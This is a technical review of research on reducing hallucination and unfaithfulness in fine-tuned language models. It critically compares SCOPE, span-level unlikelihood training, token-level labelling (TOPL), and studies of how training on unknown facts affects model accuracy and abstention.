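2. For each document in the second half, generate an unfaithful text one token at a time. With probability $1-\alpha$, draw the next token from the fine-tuned model, which has the document in its input. With probability $\alpha$, draw it from the original pretrained model, which has only the text generated so far.
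3. Train the fine-tuned model with DPO, using the reference as the preferred response and the unfaithful text as the rejected one.

In the second step, the pretrained model might follow "The Eastgate bridge closed in" with any plausible month, and the fine-tuned model might then continue from that month. One example from the paper starts from a table that lists Daniel Henry Chamberlain as the 76th governor of South Carolina, in office from 1 December 1874. With $\alpha=0.5$, the generated text calls him the 7th governor, moves the start of his term to December 1974 and adds that he belonged to the Democratic Party. The method therefore produces both wrong statements and unsupported additions without anyone having to label them.

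The main faithfulness measure for summaries was AlignScore, an entailment-based checker. The table gives its scores out of 100, first for SFT on the full training set and then for SCOPE. SAMSum contains messenger conversations, and the PubMed documents are medical papers.

| Model | SAMSum | XSum | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 80.7 → 83.7 | 56.3 → 65.1 | 46.9 → 58.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 81.6 → 84.2 | 56.5 → 66.0 | 47.5 → 58.7 |
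| Mistral-7B | 82.6 → 83.7 | 57.2 → 62.2 | 43.6 → 55.4 |

All nine increases are statistically significant. The first stage does not explain them, because SFT on half the data scored about the same as SFT on all the data for XSum and slightly lower for SAMSum. When GPT-4 was asked which of two Llama-2-7B summaries was more faithful, it chose SCOPE's over SFT's by 58% to 33% on SAMSum, 61% to 36% on XSum and 75% to 3% on PubMed.

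The human evaluation tested descriptions of Wikipedia tables, not summaries. Five volunteers each compared 25 pairs of descriptions from Llama-2-7B. They judged the SCOPE description more faithful in 50 of the 125 pairs and the SFT description more faithful in 19, with 56 ties. They had to record a tie if both descriptions contained an error, so the result doesn't show how often either model was unfaithful.

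Some of SCOPE's improvement in summarisation may come from copying more of the source. Duong and colleagues observe that its XSum summaries contain fewer hallucinations but tend to quote parts of the article. ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the journalists' summaries, fell from 34.9 to 27.6 for Llama-2-7B. Raising $\beta$ in the DPO loss from 0.1 to 5 lowered AlignScore on XSum from 65.4 to 57.5 and raised ROUGE-L from 30.7 to 33.8.

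Another of their experiments gives more direct evidence about the effect of the references. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, a general set of instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model, and tested it on XSum too.

| Training of Llama-2-7B | AlignScore on XSum | ROUGE-L on XSum |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on XSum summaries | 56.3 | 34.9 |
| SCOPE on XSum summaries | 65.1 | 27.6 |
| SFT on Alpaca | 84.7 | 19.5 |
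| SCOPE on Alpaca | 86.6 | 17.0 |

SFT on Alpaca scored 28 points higher than SFT on the journalists' summaries. That gap is about three times SCOPE's improvement on XSum. Neither model was trained on its own text, so off-policy data alone can't explain the gap. One likely reason is that XSum's references teach a model to add details, as in the Goldsmith example. The Alpaca model may also copy more or write longer summaries, so the scores don't show how much of the gap is due to faithfulness.

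### Punishing only the unsupported words

SCOPE lowers the probability of the whole rejected text relative to the reference, including any correct parts. Huang, Yan and colleagues target only the unsupported words. They are a different group from Huang, Carvalho and colleagues, whose token-labelling method also works at a finer level than the whole summary.

Four language models summarised articles from CNN/DM and XSum and conversations from SAMSum. GPT-4o then marked the spans in each summary that the source did not support. It marked no spans in 64,219 summaries and at least one in 47,678. Depending on the dataset, 64% to 83% of Llama-3.2-1B's summaries had marked spans, compared with 17% to 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's.

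The baseline was SFT on the faithful summaries only. Three other methods also used the unfaithful summaries, weighting them by $\epsilon$ and the faithful ones by $1-\epsilon$.

Gradient ascent reverses the SFT loss on the marked tokens. If $p$ is the model's probability for such a token, the loss is $\epsilon\log p$, which falls as the token becomes less probable. Unlikelihood training uses $-\epsilon\log(1-p)$ instead. Both losses discourage the token, but at different rates. The derivative with respect to the token's logit is $\epsilon(1-p)$ for gradient ascent and $\epsilon p$ for unlikelihood training:

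| Probability of the unsupported token | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 $\epsilon$ | 0.90 $\epsilon$ |
| 0.50 | 0.50 $\epsilon$ | 0.50 $\epsilon$ |
| 0.01 | 0.99 $\epsilon$ | 0.01 $\epsilon$ |

If the model confidently writes "October" for "November", unlikelihood training corrects it strongly at first and hardly at all once "October" is improbable. Gradient ascent corrects it weakly at first and most strongly once "October" is already improbable, and its loss has no lower limit. This probably explains why gradient ascent worked only with $\epsilon$ around 0.01. Larger values eventually left the model unable to write coherent text, while unlikelihood training still improved the scores at 0.7.

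Task vector negation combines two separately fine-tuned models. If $\tau_{\text{pos}}$ is the change in weights from fine-tuning on faithful summaries and $\tau_{\text{neg}}$ the change from fine-tuning on unfaithful ones, the final weights are

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{pre}} + (1-\epsilon)\,\tau_{\text{pos}} - \epsilon\,\tau_{\text{neg}}$$

Both kinds of fine-tuning also teach the model how to write a summary. Any part the two resulting changes share is multiplied by $1-2\epsilon$, which is 0.4 at the experiments' setting of $\epsilon=0.3$ and zero at $\epsilon=0.5$. This may be why large values of $\epsilon$ harmed most of the models.

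The table below shows the results for XSum. The first number in each cell is the G-Eval score, which here is GPT-4o's rating of consistency out of 5, and the second is AlignScore, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | SFT on faithful summaries | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood training | Task vector negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.875 / 0.855 | 3.838 / 0.858 | 4.100 / 0.895 | 3.741 / 0.841 |
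| SmolLM2-1.7B | 3.993 / 0.864 | 4.031 / 0.868 | 4.237 / 0.898 | 4.089 / 0.885 |
| OLMo2-7B | 4.379 / 0.893 | 4.424 / 0.906 | 4.601 / 0.921 | 4.545 / 0.909 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.585 / 0.906 | 4.632 / 0.909 | 4.702 / 0.919 | 4.686 / 0.935 |

Unlikelihood training raised both scores for every model on all three datasets. Task vector negation gave Llama-3.1-8B its highest AlignScore on each dataset but lowered Llama-3.2-1B's G-Eval rating on all three.

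GPT-4o both marked the training data and gave the G-Eval ratings, and nobody checked its marks against human labels. The models may therefore have learned to avoid what GPT-4o flags, whether or not the flags were correct. AlignScore comes from a different model, so its agreement with G-Eval on unlikelihood training is more convincing. A third metric, BARTScore, often fell. It measures how probable the source is given the summary, so it would fall if the summaries left out more of the source. Huang, Yan and colleagues attribute the fall to the training objectives and draw no conclusions from BARTScore, but they do not test for omissions.

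Each model also appears to have trained on the pooled summaries of all four models, which would make the training text only partly on-policy. In that case, Llama-3.2-1B wrote only 10% of the faithful summaries it was trained on, and Llama-3.1-8B wrote 38%.

### Separating the author from the other changes

| Comparison | Author of the text | Negative examples | Reward | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
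| GOLD and SFT | Same | None | Added, with token weights | Overlap with references |
| Distillation on the student's text and on fixed text | Changed | None | None, same teacher | Overlap with references |
| Distillation with more or less entailment reward | Same | None, apart from samples with low rewards | Changed | Entailment score |
| SCOPE and SFT | Same for preferred text, models for rejected text | Added | None, but DPO replaces the SFT loss | AlignScore |
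| Span-level methods and SFT | Same four models | Added | None | G-Eval and AlignScore |

Only Agarwal and colleagues' distillation comparison changes who wrote the training text and nothing else, but it doesn't measure faithfulness. The experiments that measure faithfulness also add a reward or negative examples, so their gains can't be credited to on-policy data alone. The distillation comparison would test whether on-policy data improves faithfulness if someone scored the same student models' summaries against the articles and controlled for copying.

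SCOPE also provides a limited test of on-policy preference data, because $\alpha$ controls how close the rejected text is to the model's own. At $\alpha=0$, every rejected text is an ordinary sample from the fine-tuned model. This resembles SPIN, which Song and Zheng describe as repeatedly contrasting the previous model's responses with fixed demonstrations. Duong and colleagues found that at low values of $\alpha$, the probabilities of the preferred and rejected texts both fell and the model began to repeat itself. At high values, the rejected text was so unrelated to the document that the model learned almost nothing beyond SFT. Values between 0.4 and 0.6 gave the best results.

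Rejected text very close to the model's own was harmful here, but the amount of error changed along with the text's source. At $\alpha=0.1$, about 12% of 20-token texts would contain no token from the pretrained model. Many of those could be faithful, but DPO would still train the model against them. A fair comparison of on-policy and off-policy pairs would need rejected summaries with similar errors from both the model and another writer.

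## A summarisation experiment that labels tokens instead of imitating them

SCOPE and the span-level methods use unfaithful text as a bad example, but they still train the model to write the faithful text, whoever wrote it. Huang and colleagues instead propose token-level off-policy labelling (TOPL), in which the model reads another model's summaries and learns only to classify each token as good or bad. Their premise is that off-policy text harms a model that learns to generate it but can help one that learns to judge it. If so, developers could keep using other writers' text and change only the training objective.

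### Where the labels come from

The training text comes from FAVA, a dataset that Mishra, Asai and colleagues built for *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (2024). Its original purpose was to train a model that finds and corrects errors in other models' answers. They had ChatGPT (a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5) rewrite about 30,000 Wikipedia passages in randomly chosen genres, such as a blog article or a tweet. Another 5,000 examples came from question-and-answer pairs. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then inserted errors of six types, one type at a time, and tagged each change. The examples below are invented and use the report about the Eastgate bridge.

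| Error type | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong entity | The bridge closed in October. |
| Wrong relation | The port authority opened the bridge in November. |
| Contradictory sentence | The bridge has never needed repairs. |
| Invented thing | Divers found the cracks with a Harlow pier scanner. (No such device exists.) |
| Subjective claim | Eastgate is the finest bridge in the country. |
| Unverifiable claim | The harbour master crosses the bridge every Sunday. |

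Each type makes up roughly 15% of the errors, and a Wikipedia passage contains 3.1 errors on average. Mishra and colleagues define an error by comparison with world knowledge, not with a source. But the errors go into a rewrite of a known passage, so most should also be unfaithful to that passage.

TOPL labels every token in an inserted span "bad" and every other token "good". In "The Eastgate bridge closed in October because of cracked piers", only the inserted word "October" is labelled bad. If ChatGPT added an unsupported detail while rewriting the passage, that detail is labelled good. Mishra and colleagues checked 50 examples by hand and found that most met their criteria, so the labels are probably sound overall but not perfect. An omission leaves no token to label, so TOPL can't directly teach a model to include important information.

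About a third of the labelled tokens are bad, far more than in most real summaries. An earlier method, *TLDR* (Fu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), used a more natural mix, with over 95% good tokens. Fu and colleagues trained models that read both images and text to label the tokens of image captions and of answers about images, which Llama-3.1-70B had corrupted with small edits. Their best model labelled 98.9% of tokens correctly, but its average precision on the bad ones, a measure of how well it ranks them above good ones, was only 45.7 out of 100. The main purpose was to detect hallucinations, but Fu and colleagues also claim that the training improves the underlying model's own output, which is the goal of TOPL.

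### How judging could change writing

Training and using a TOPL model takes four steps:

1. The model reads a document and a corrupted summary. Its computation stops at an intermediate layer, where each token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context.
2. A small classifier, called a head, turns the hidden state $H_k$ of token $k$ into one number. A sigmoid function converts this into $p_k$, the estimated probability that the token is good.
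3. Training adjusts the head and a LoRA update to the model's layers so that the estimates match the labels.
4. The experimenters discard the head and add the LoRA update to the original weights. The model then generates text in the ordinary way, with its original output layer.

The loss is binary cross-entropy. With $z_k = 1$ for a good token and $z_k = 0$ for a bad one, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TOPL}} = -\sum_k \left[z_k \log p_k + (1-z_k)\log(1-p_k)\right]$$

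Its derivative with respect to the head's output for token $k$ is $p_k - z_k$. The size of the update therefore depends on how wrong the classifier is about a token, whereas in SFT it depends on how unlikely the model was to write that token. The table compares the two, again with invented numbers.

| Token in the training text | Label | Probability of writing it | Estimated probability that it is good | SFT derivative | TOPL derivative |
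|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "on", in "closed on 3 November" | Good | 0.01 | 0.95 | −0.99 | −0.05 |
| "November" | Good | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| "October" | Bad | 0.01 | 0.40 | – | +0.40 |

The derivatives apply to different quantities, so they can be compared only within a column. Unlike SFT, TOPL has a much larger derivative for the wrong month than for the harmless choice of wording. If off-policy SFT is harmful because it makes large updates on improbable tokens, TOPL should avoid much of the damage.

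It is less obvious why TOPL should improve a model's writing. The classifier judges "October" after reading it, but when generating text, the model has to choose the month before writing it. The loss contains no next-token probabilities, so it doesn't directly make "October" less likely. Any benefit has to come through the shared layers. If they learn to represent more clearly whether a detail agrees with the document, later layers may use that information when choosing the next word. But the loss doesn't guarantee this, and the update could equally make the model's writing worse.

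Huang and colleagues tried LoRA on different ranges of layers and got the largest gains from the middle ones, with some further benefit from adding the early ones. Including the final layers helped little or made the results worse. They suggest that the final layers are closely tied to turning hidden states into words, so a classification objective may disrupt them. TOPL therefore trains the first 30 of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers, the first 28 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 and the first 28 of Gemma-3-4B's 34.

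### Results on new documents

Huang and colleagues trained each model on FAVA and had it summarise up to 300 documents from each of 11 other datasets, as well as held-out documents from FAVA. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B scored each sentence against the document. Besides SFT, DPO and unlikelihood training, there were three baselines:

- TDPO is a version of DPO that works token by token.
- TLDR is Fu and colleagues' method applied to text. It has the same kind of objective as TOPL but trains every layer.
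- SOPL, the sequence-level version of TOPL, learns one label for a whole summary: good if it is unaltered, bad if it contains inserted errors.

In each cell below, the first score is the average over the 11 new datasets and the second is for held-out FAVA documents.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPL | 0.873 / 0.869 | 0.862 / 0.871 | 0.840 / 0.812 |
| SFT | 0.851 / 0.843 | 0.856 / 0.844 | 0.822 / 0.837 |
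| DPO | 0.847 / 0.849 | 0.856 / 0.844 | 0.812 / 0.848 |
| Unlikelihood training | 0.837 / 0.838 | 0.866 / 0.842 | 0.830 / 0.834 |
| TLDR | 0.853 / 0.836 | 0.851 / 0.876 | 0.833 / 0.783 |
| TDPO | 0.806 / 0.830 | 0.854 / 0.854 | 0.789 / 0.830 |
| SOPL | 0.843 / 0.812 | 0.814 / 0.793 | 0.816 / 0.736 |

On the new datasets, TOPL beat SFT on all three models. On Qwen it led by 0.022, which is larger than the reported variation of 0.009 for TOPL and 0.004 for SFT. If the scores are read as probabilities, that lead is roughly two more supported sentences in every hundred. On Llama, TOPL led SFT by only 0.006, and unlikelihood training did slightly better than TOPL.

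TOPL's worst result was with Gemma on held-out FAVA documents, where DPO came first and TOPL came fifth of the seven methods, behind SFT. This is odd because TOPL's training documents came from the same dataset. TOPL's lead over SFT was larger on unfamiliar documents than on FAVA only with Gemma, where it rose from −0.025 to 0.018. It fell from 0.026 to 0.022 with Qwen and from 0.027 to 0.006 with Llama. This complicates any explanation based on distribution shift, because the lead should be larger on unfamiliar documents if imitation did its damage mainly there.

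TOPL was still ahead on the new datasets for all three models when whole summaries were scored instead of sentences, though this comparison covered only some of the methods. TOPL's summaries were often shorter than SFT's on Qwen and Llama, but on Gemma they averaged 4.6 sentences, slightly more than SFT's and about one more than before training, so shorter summaries don't explain the results. TOPL never trained Gemma to write summaries, so the extra sentence also shows that learning to judge text can change a model's writing in ways unrelated to the labels.

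In the translation experiment, Qwen3-8B learned from human quality annotations on individual words of translations in four language pairs, including English to German and Romanian to English. On new text in the same language pairs, TOPL had an XCOMET score of 0.930, compared with 0.923 for TLDR, 0.919 for SFT and 0.897 for unlikelihood training. The methods ranked in the same order on held-out text from the training collection. These labels don't depend on errors that a language model inserted on request, as FAVA's do, so TOPL's benefit isn't limited to artificial mistakes. However, XCOMET measures overall translation quality, so some of the difference may be unrelated to faithfulness.

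### What the labels contribute

Huang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on altered versions of the labels.

| Version | Labelled tokens | Share labelled good |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.91 million | 67% |
| Random | 2.91 million | 50% |
| Balanced | 1.40 million | 50% |
| Mostly bad | 1.43 million | 33% |
| Mostly good | 1.38 million | 66% |
| Good only | 1.95 million | 100% |
| Larger balanced set | 1.82 million | 50% |

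The balanced, mostly bad and mostly good sets have about the same number of tokens and produced models with similar scores. Training on good tokens alone gave much worse results than training on the larger balanced set, even though the good-only set had slightly more tokens. This makes sense given the loss, because if every label is "good", the classifier can succeed by giving every token a high probability, without using the document. The derivative $p_k - 1$ then shrinks towards zero for every token, which leaves little signal for updating the LoRA weights.

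Random labels were a harder test because they contain no information about faithfulness and so should not help. They substantially lowered Llama's and Gemma's scores, which is good evidence that correct labels matter for those models. But Qwen still scored higher after training on random labels than before. Huang and colleagues point to Shao and others (2025), who found that Qwen models can also improve with meaningless rewards in reinforcement learning.

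Something other than learning to recognise errors must therefore have raised Qwen's score. The update might have changed how much the model copies or how it phrases a summary, and the checker might have scored the result higher. TOPL also had its largest lead over SFT on Qwen. To find out how much the labels contribute there, the right baseline for TOPL is Qwen trained on random labels, not Qwen before training.

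### Inside the LoRA update

LoRA's structure makes it possible to examine what each method learned. For a hidden state $h$ entering a weight matrix $W$, the updated layer computes

$$h' = Wh + \frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} v_i\,(c_i^{\top}h)$$

where $c_i$ is a row of $A$ and $v_i$ is a column of $B$. The product $c_i^{\top}h$ is a single number that measures how strongly $h$ points in the direction $c_i$. The layer then adds the vector $v_i$ in proportion to that number. Huang and colleagues interpret this as conditional steering, in which $A$ detects a condition and $B$ supplies the response. With $r=4$, each adapted matrix has four such pairs.

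If $A$ detects unsupported content, its output should differ between good and bad tokens. Huang and colleagues measured this difference with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good token scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. On Qwen, AUROC averaged over the adapted layers was 0.754 for TOPL, 0.627 for SFT, 0.606 for SOPL and 0.603 for DPO. TOPL separated the tokens best in the middle and later layers.

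They suggest that this separation could indicate how well a model will generalise, because the method with the highest AUROC also had the highest score on new datasets. They don't claim that one causes the other, and the evidence for even a correlation is thin, because it comes from only four methods, three of which have nearly the same AUROC. TOPL trains the model to separate good tokens from bad ones, so its high AUROC mostly confirms that the training worked. A model could separate the tokens well and still not use the distinction when writing.

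The steering test gets closer to cause and effect. Huang and colleagues took the difference between the average representations of good tokens, $\mu_+$, and bad tokens, $\mu_-$, passed it through $B$ and added a multiple of the result to the model's hidden states:

$$\Delta h = \lambda(\mu_+ - \mu_-)B$$

They did this only in the parts of the model where $A$ separated the tokens well. A positive $\lambda$ should push the model towards supported text and a negative one towards unsupported text. For TOPL, as $\lambda$ increased from negative values, the checker's score rose to a peak and then fell, presumably because too strong a push disrupts the model. The intervention had much less effect on the SFT model.

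This shows that TOPL's $B$ matrices contain directions that affect the score, but it doesn't explain why TOPL did better than the other methods. SOPL also responded clearly to steering, as did DPO when it started from the instruction-tuned model, yet both scored lower on Qwen than SFT, which hardly responded. Huang and colleagues therefore attribute TOPL's advantage to $A$, which controls when the steering applies. That is plausible, but it rests on the same AUROC comparison.

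### Was imitation the problem?

With the same off-policy dataset, changing the objective and the layers raised Qwen's score on new documents from 0.806 to 0.873, so the origin of the text doesn't determine the outcome. But two of the baselines are evidence against imitation being what makes the difference. SOPL, like TOPL, trains the model to judge the text rather than write it, yet it scored below SFT on all three models. On Llama, SOPL trained the same layers as TOPL and scored 0.048 lower, so judging was not enough without labels that locate the errors. Unlikelihood training, which works directly on the model's next-token probabilities, beat TOPL on Llama.

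TLDR's results suggest that much of TOPL's lead comes from leaving the final layers unchanged. Averaged over the three models, TOPL beat SFT by 0.015 on new datasets, while TLDR, which applies a similar objective to every layer, beat it by only 0.003. The layers may not explain the whole difference, because TOPL and TLDR also used different learning rates on Qwen and apparently different batch sizes. SFT trained every layer too, so a fairer comparison would restrict it to the layers that TOPL uses, since leaving the final layers unchanged might also help SFT. TOPL would have had a further advantage if Huang and colleagues chose its layers by its scores on the test datasets.

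FAVA is an unusual choice of text to imitate. Its targets are passages that a 2023 version of ChatGPT rewrote as blog articles, tweets and other genres, and Qwen3-8B may well write more faithful summaries without training on them. SFT could have learned an unsuitable style or a weaker model's mistakes, and a better dataset might have removed SFT's disadvantage. TOPL is less affected by this problem because it doesn't have to reproduce the text. That is useful when the only available text is poor, but it doesn't show that imitating good off-policy text is harmful.

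TOPL's lead over SFT also doesn't show that SFT did any harm. SFT could have made the models more faithful, just by less than TOPL did. Even comparing SFT with the starting model would show only its net effect, which combines the change of author with the content of the examples, the genre and the amount of training. If SFT scored higher than the starting model, useful examples might have outweighed some damage from unfamiliar wording. If it scored lower, the cause might be ChatGPT's errors, which would be just as harmful in the model's own words.

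A single checker also produced all the summarisation scores, and its bias toward one model's style could explain a difference of 0.02. The length analysis doesn't rule out extra copying either. All three models have between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and a larger model might respond differently to both kinds of training.

A direct test of the premise would need an on-policy arm, which the experiment lacks. Each model would summarise the training documents itself, and a checker would remove the unfaithful summaries. GPT-4 could then insert the same kinds of error into these summaries and into another writer's summaries of the same documents, filtered in the same way. Training with SFT and TOPL on each set, in the same layers, would give four models to compare. If imitation of off-policy text is the problem, SFT should do clearly better when trained on the model's own summaries, while TOPL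 should do about equally well with either set. If SFT does no better with the model's own summaries, its lower scores are due to the objective, the layers or FAVA itself.

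## Experiments with training text the model cannot support

One explanation is that imitation might do harm through the claims in the training text, regardless of its style. A journalist may add a bridge's construction date from memory, but the model may lack that information. The model may then learn to state a date in the next document even when it has no basis for one.

Many researchers credit this account to a 2023 talk by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that he called one type of hallucination "pattern completion behavior", in which the model fails to express its own uncertainty. The idea is older than the talk, and *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) also cites a 2021 essay by Leo Gao, "Behavior cloning is miscalibrated".

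If the account is right, training on another writer's text is risky because that text draws on different knowledge from the model's. A model's own text should contain fewer statements the model has no basis for, though it will still contain some, because some of a model's output is guesswork.

### Summaries that say more than the article

Such statements are common in the XSum collection. Its reference summaries are the sentences BBC journalists wrote to introduce their articles, and they may include facts that the rest of the article doesn't. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators check the references for 500 articles and summaries of the same articles by four systems trained on XSum. The table gives the share of summaries in which all three annotators marked at least one word.

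| Writer | Any unsupported content | Additions from outside the article | Misused material from the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 76.9% | 73.1% | 7.4% |
| PtGen | 75.3% | 63.3% | 19.9% |
| TConvS2S | 78.5% | 71.5% | 17.7% |
| TranS2S | 79.3% | 68.1% | 19.1% |
| BertS2S | 73.1% | 64.1% | 16.9% |

Many of the journalists' additions are specific details. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) reports that 35.9% of the same 500 references contain an added name or other entity and 18.2% contain an added number or quantity.

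The systems added outside material nearly as often as the journalists did, but what they added was mostly false. Only 2.6% to 7.8% of their summaries were unfaithful but true. BertS2S had the highest share, and it was the only one of the four with pretraining, so the others had little besides XSum from which to learn about the world. This is what the account predicts if a model picks up the habit of adding details without the knowledge behind it. (Maynez and colleagues assumed that the journalists' additions were true and didn't check them.)

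The evidence is still only a correlation, because none of the systems trained on references without additions. The references also can't explain all of the systems' errors. The systems misused material from the article more than twice as often as the journalists did, which suggests that the systems had trouble understanding it.

### Known and unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues tested the account by controlling how many of the training facts were new to the model. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google model, and short questions about people, places and works, such as "Where is Paris located?" There was no document to consult. For each question they gave the model ten different prompts, each with four worked examples, and sampled answers in two ways: once by always taking the most probable token, and 16 times with some randomness. This gave them four categories:

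- HighlyKnown: the most probable answer is right with every prompt.
- MaybeKnown: it is right with some prompts.
- WeaklyKnown: it is never right, but a random sample sometimes is.
- Unknown: the model never gives the right answer.

They then fine-tuned the model on facts from one category at a time. The table shows its accuracy on new questions when it did best on a development set (usually after 5 to 10 passes over the data) and after 50 passes, by which point it had learned every training answer.

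| Training facts | All test questions | HighlyKnown test questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% → 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% → 35.4% | 95.0% → 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% |

After long training on Unknown facts, the model got wrong almost half of the questions it had reliably answered before. The damage came late because the model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. In mixed datasets, removing the Unknown examples made almost no difference if training stopped early, but a large difference after 50 passes.

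A simple regression on the mixed datasets summarises the pattern:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

$N$ is the size of the dataset, and the other two counts include only examples that the model has already learned. If half the examples are Unknown, learning all of them lowers accuracy by about 4 percentage points. The harm also spread to kinds of question that were not in the training data, where the coefficients were 3.2 and −3.0. Learning new facts about where places are could therefore make the model worse at answering questions about who founded a company.

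These results show that training on new facts can damage a model's old knowledge. Schulman's claim is slightly different, because it concerns a model that asserts things it has no basis for. Most of these tests required the model to answer every question, so a guess about something it didn't know counted as wrong both before and after training.

In a further test, Gekhman and colleagues let the model abstain by replacing the answers to Unknown training questions with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model answered was then 61.8% at both stopping points, whereas with the original answers it fell from 43.0% at the early point to 38.8% at the later one. But the model trained with the replacement answers answered only 58.7% of the questions at the early point. It got about 36% of all questions right, compared with 43% for the model trained with the original answers, so it must have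 abstained on some questions that it could have answered correctly.

### Forgetting on newer models

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on two sizes of Qwen 2.5 and on Llama 3.1-8B. They trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. With the smallest model, Qwen 2.5-1.5B, accuracy on other well-known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed near 96% when the unknown facts were left out. The larger models showed the same pattern, so the effect isn't limited to PaLM 2-S.

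They also tested two explanations for the damage. SFT may teach a model to answer regardless of what it knows, in which case any unknown fact should do similar damage. Or new facts may interfere with stored ones, in which case the damage should depend on how similar the two are. To separate these explanations, they taught the model which country each of many invented places belongs to. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million invented places, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the identifiers lowered it by no more than 4 points at any scale.

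The harm increased with the similarity between the invented places and real cities in the model's internal representations before training. The results below are for 10,000 places.

| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
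| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The formula for the update at one token says nothing about its effect on other inputs. Kaplan and colleagues derive that effect for a simplified model, in which facts are stored as associations between vectors. If training teaches that a new place is in country $a$, the score of country $y$ for an old place changes by

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar{u}\rangle\;\langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

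Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $k_{\text{new}}$ and $k_{\text{old}}$ are the model's representations of the two places, $u_y$ and $u_a$ are the output vectors of the two countries, and $\bar{u}$ is the average output vector under the model's current prediction. Angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to the similarity between the two places' representations. The derivation predicts which facts will degrade most, but not by how much.

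Kaplan and colleagues conclude that interference is a main cause of the errors. That seems right for facts the model could previously recall, but their test rules out only a crude version of Schulman's account. A model can easily distinguish "Loc_fcfb46ee" from the name of a city, so it could learn to guess a country only for inputs that look like unfamiliar place names. That behavior would also do more harm when the invented names are realistic.

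Their remedy, self-distillation, adds a loss term that keeps the model's token probabilities close to those of an earlier copy of itself, which had learned only the question format. The drop in accuracy shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. But limiting changes in the output probabilities would restrain both a guessing habit and interference, so this result doesn't show which of them caused the drop either.

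The problem also appears with more ordinary training text. When Qwen 2.5-1.5B was trained on 15,000 Alpaca examples, its factual accuracy fell 7.4 points from the peak with standard SFT, but only 1.7 points with self-distillation. Self-distillation also did slightly better on a test of instruction following.

### Learning what to say when the answer is unfamiliar

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the guessing habit more directly. They reason that a model can't use what it knows to predict the answers to unfamiliar training questions, but it can still lower its loss by learning what those answers usually look like. If it has to use one distribution $P$ for all of them, the loss is

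$$-\sum_{v} n_v \log P(v)$$

where $n_v$ is the number of unfamiliar examples with answer $v$. The minimum is at $P(v) = n_v/N$, with $N$ the total number of such examples. The best blind guess is therefore to give each answer as often as it occurs among the unfamiliar examples.

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on multiple-choice questions. The correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while those to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. On new questions, the model chose the right letter when the material was familiar. As questions became less familiar, its probabilities moved towards an even split between B and C. When the unfamiliar training answers were also spread evenly, its probabilities moved towards an even split over all four letters.

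A second experiment used trivia questions with short written answers. A model trained on the correct answer to every question gave more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions gave that response more often instead. A third model was trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, assigned to questions at random, and how often it abstained didn't depend on familiarity. The second model had therefore learned when to abstain because its "I don't know" answers were paired with questions it was unfamiliar with, and the number of those answers alone wasn't enough.

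Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Suppose a correct answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 3. A guess with probability $p$ of being right then earns $5p - 3$ on average. If abstaining also loses 3 points, the model should always guess. If abstaining scores 0, it should guess only when $p$ is above 0.6. Kang and colleagues trained models with each of these rewards. On unfamiliar questions, the models that lost points for abstaining mostly guessed, and the others mostly abstained.

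These experiments are the best support for Schulman's account because they change what the model learns to say about unfamiliar material, and the same change appears in its answers to new questions. They also show that the habit need not be harmful. If the training text leaves out what the model doesn't know, the model can learn to leave such things out too.

### Phrases borrowed from the training set

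A model can also repeat content from its training text where it doesn't belong. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on general instructions with answers written by people. Four experts marked false or unhelpful phrases in its responses, then searched the training set for their origin. One answer about the largest and shortest words in English drew on training examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom.

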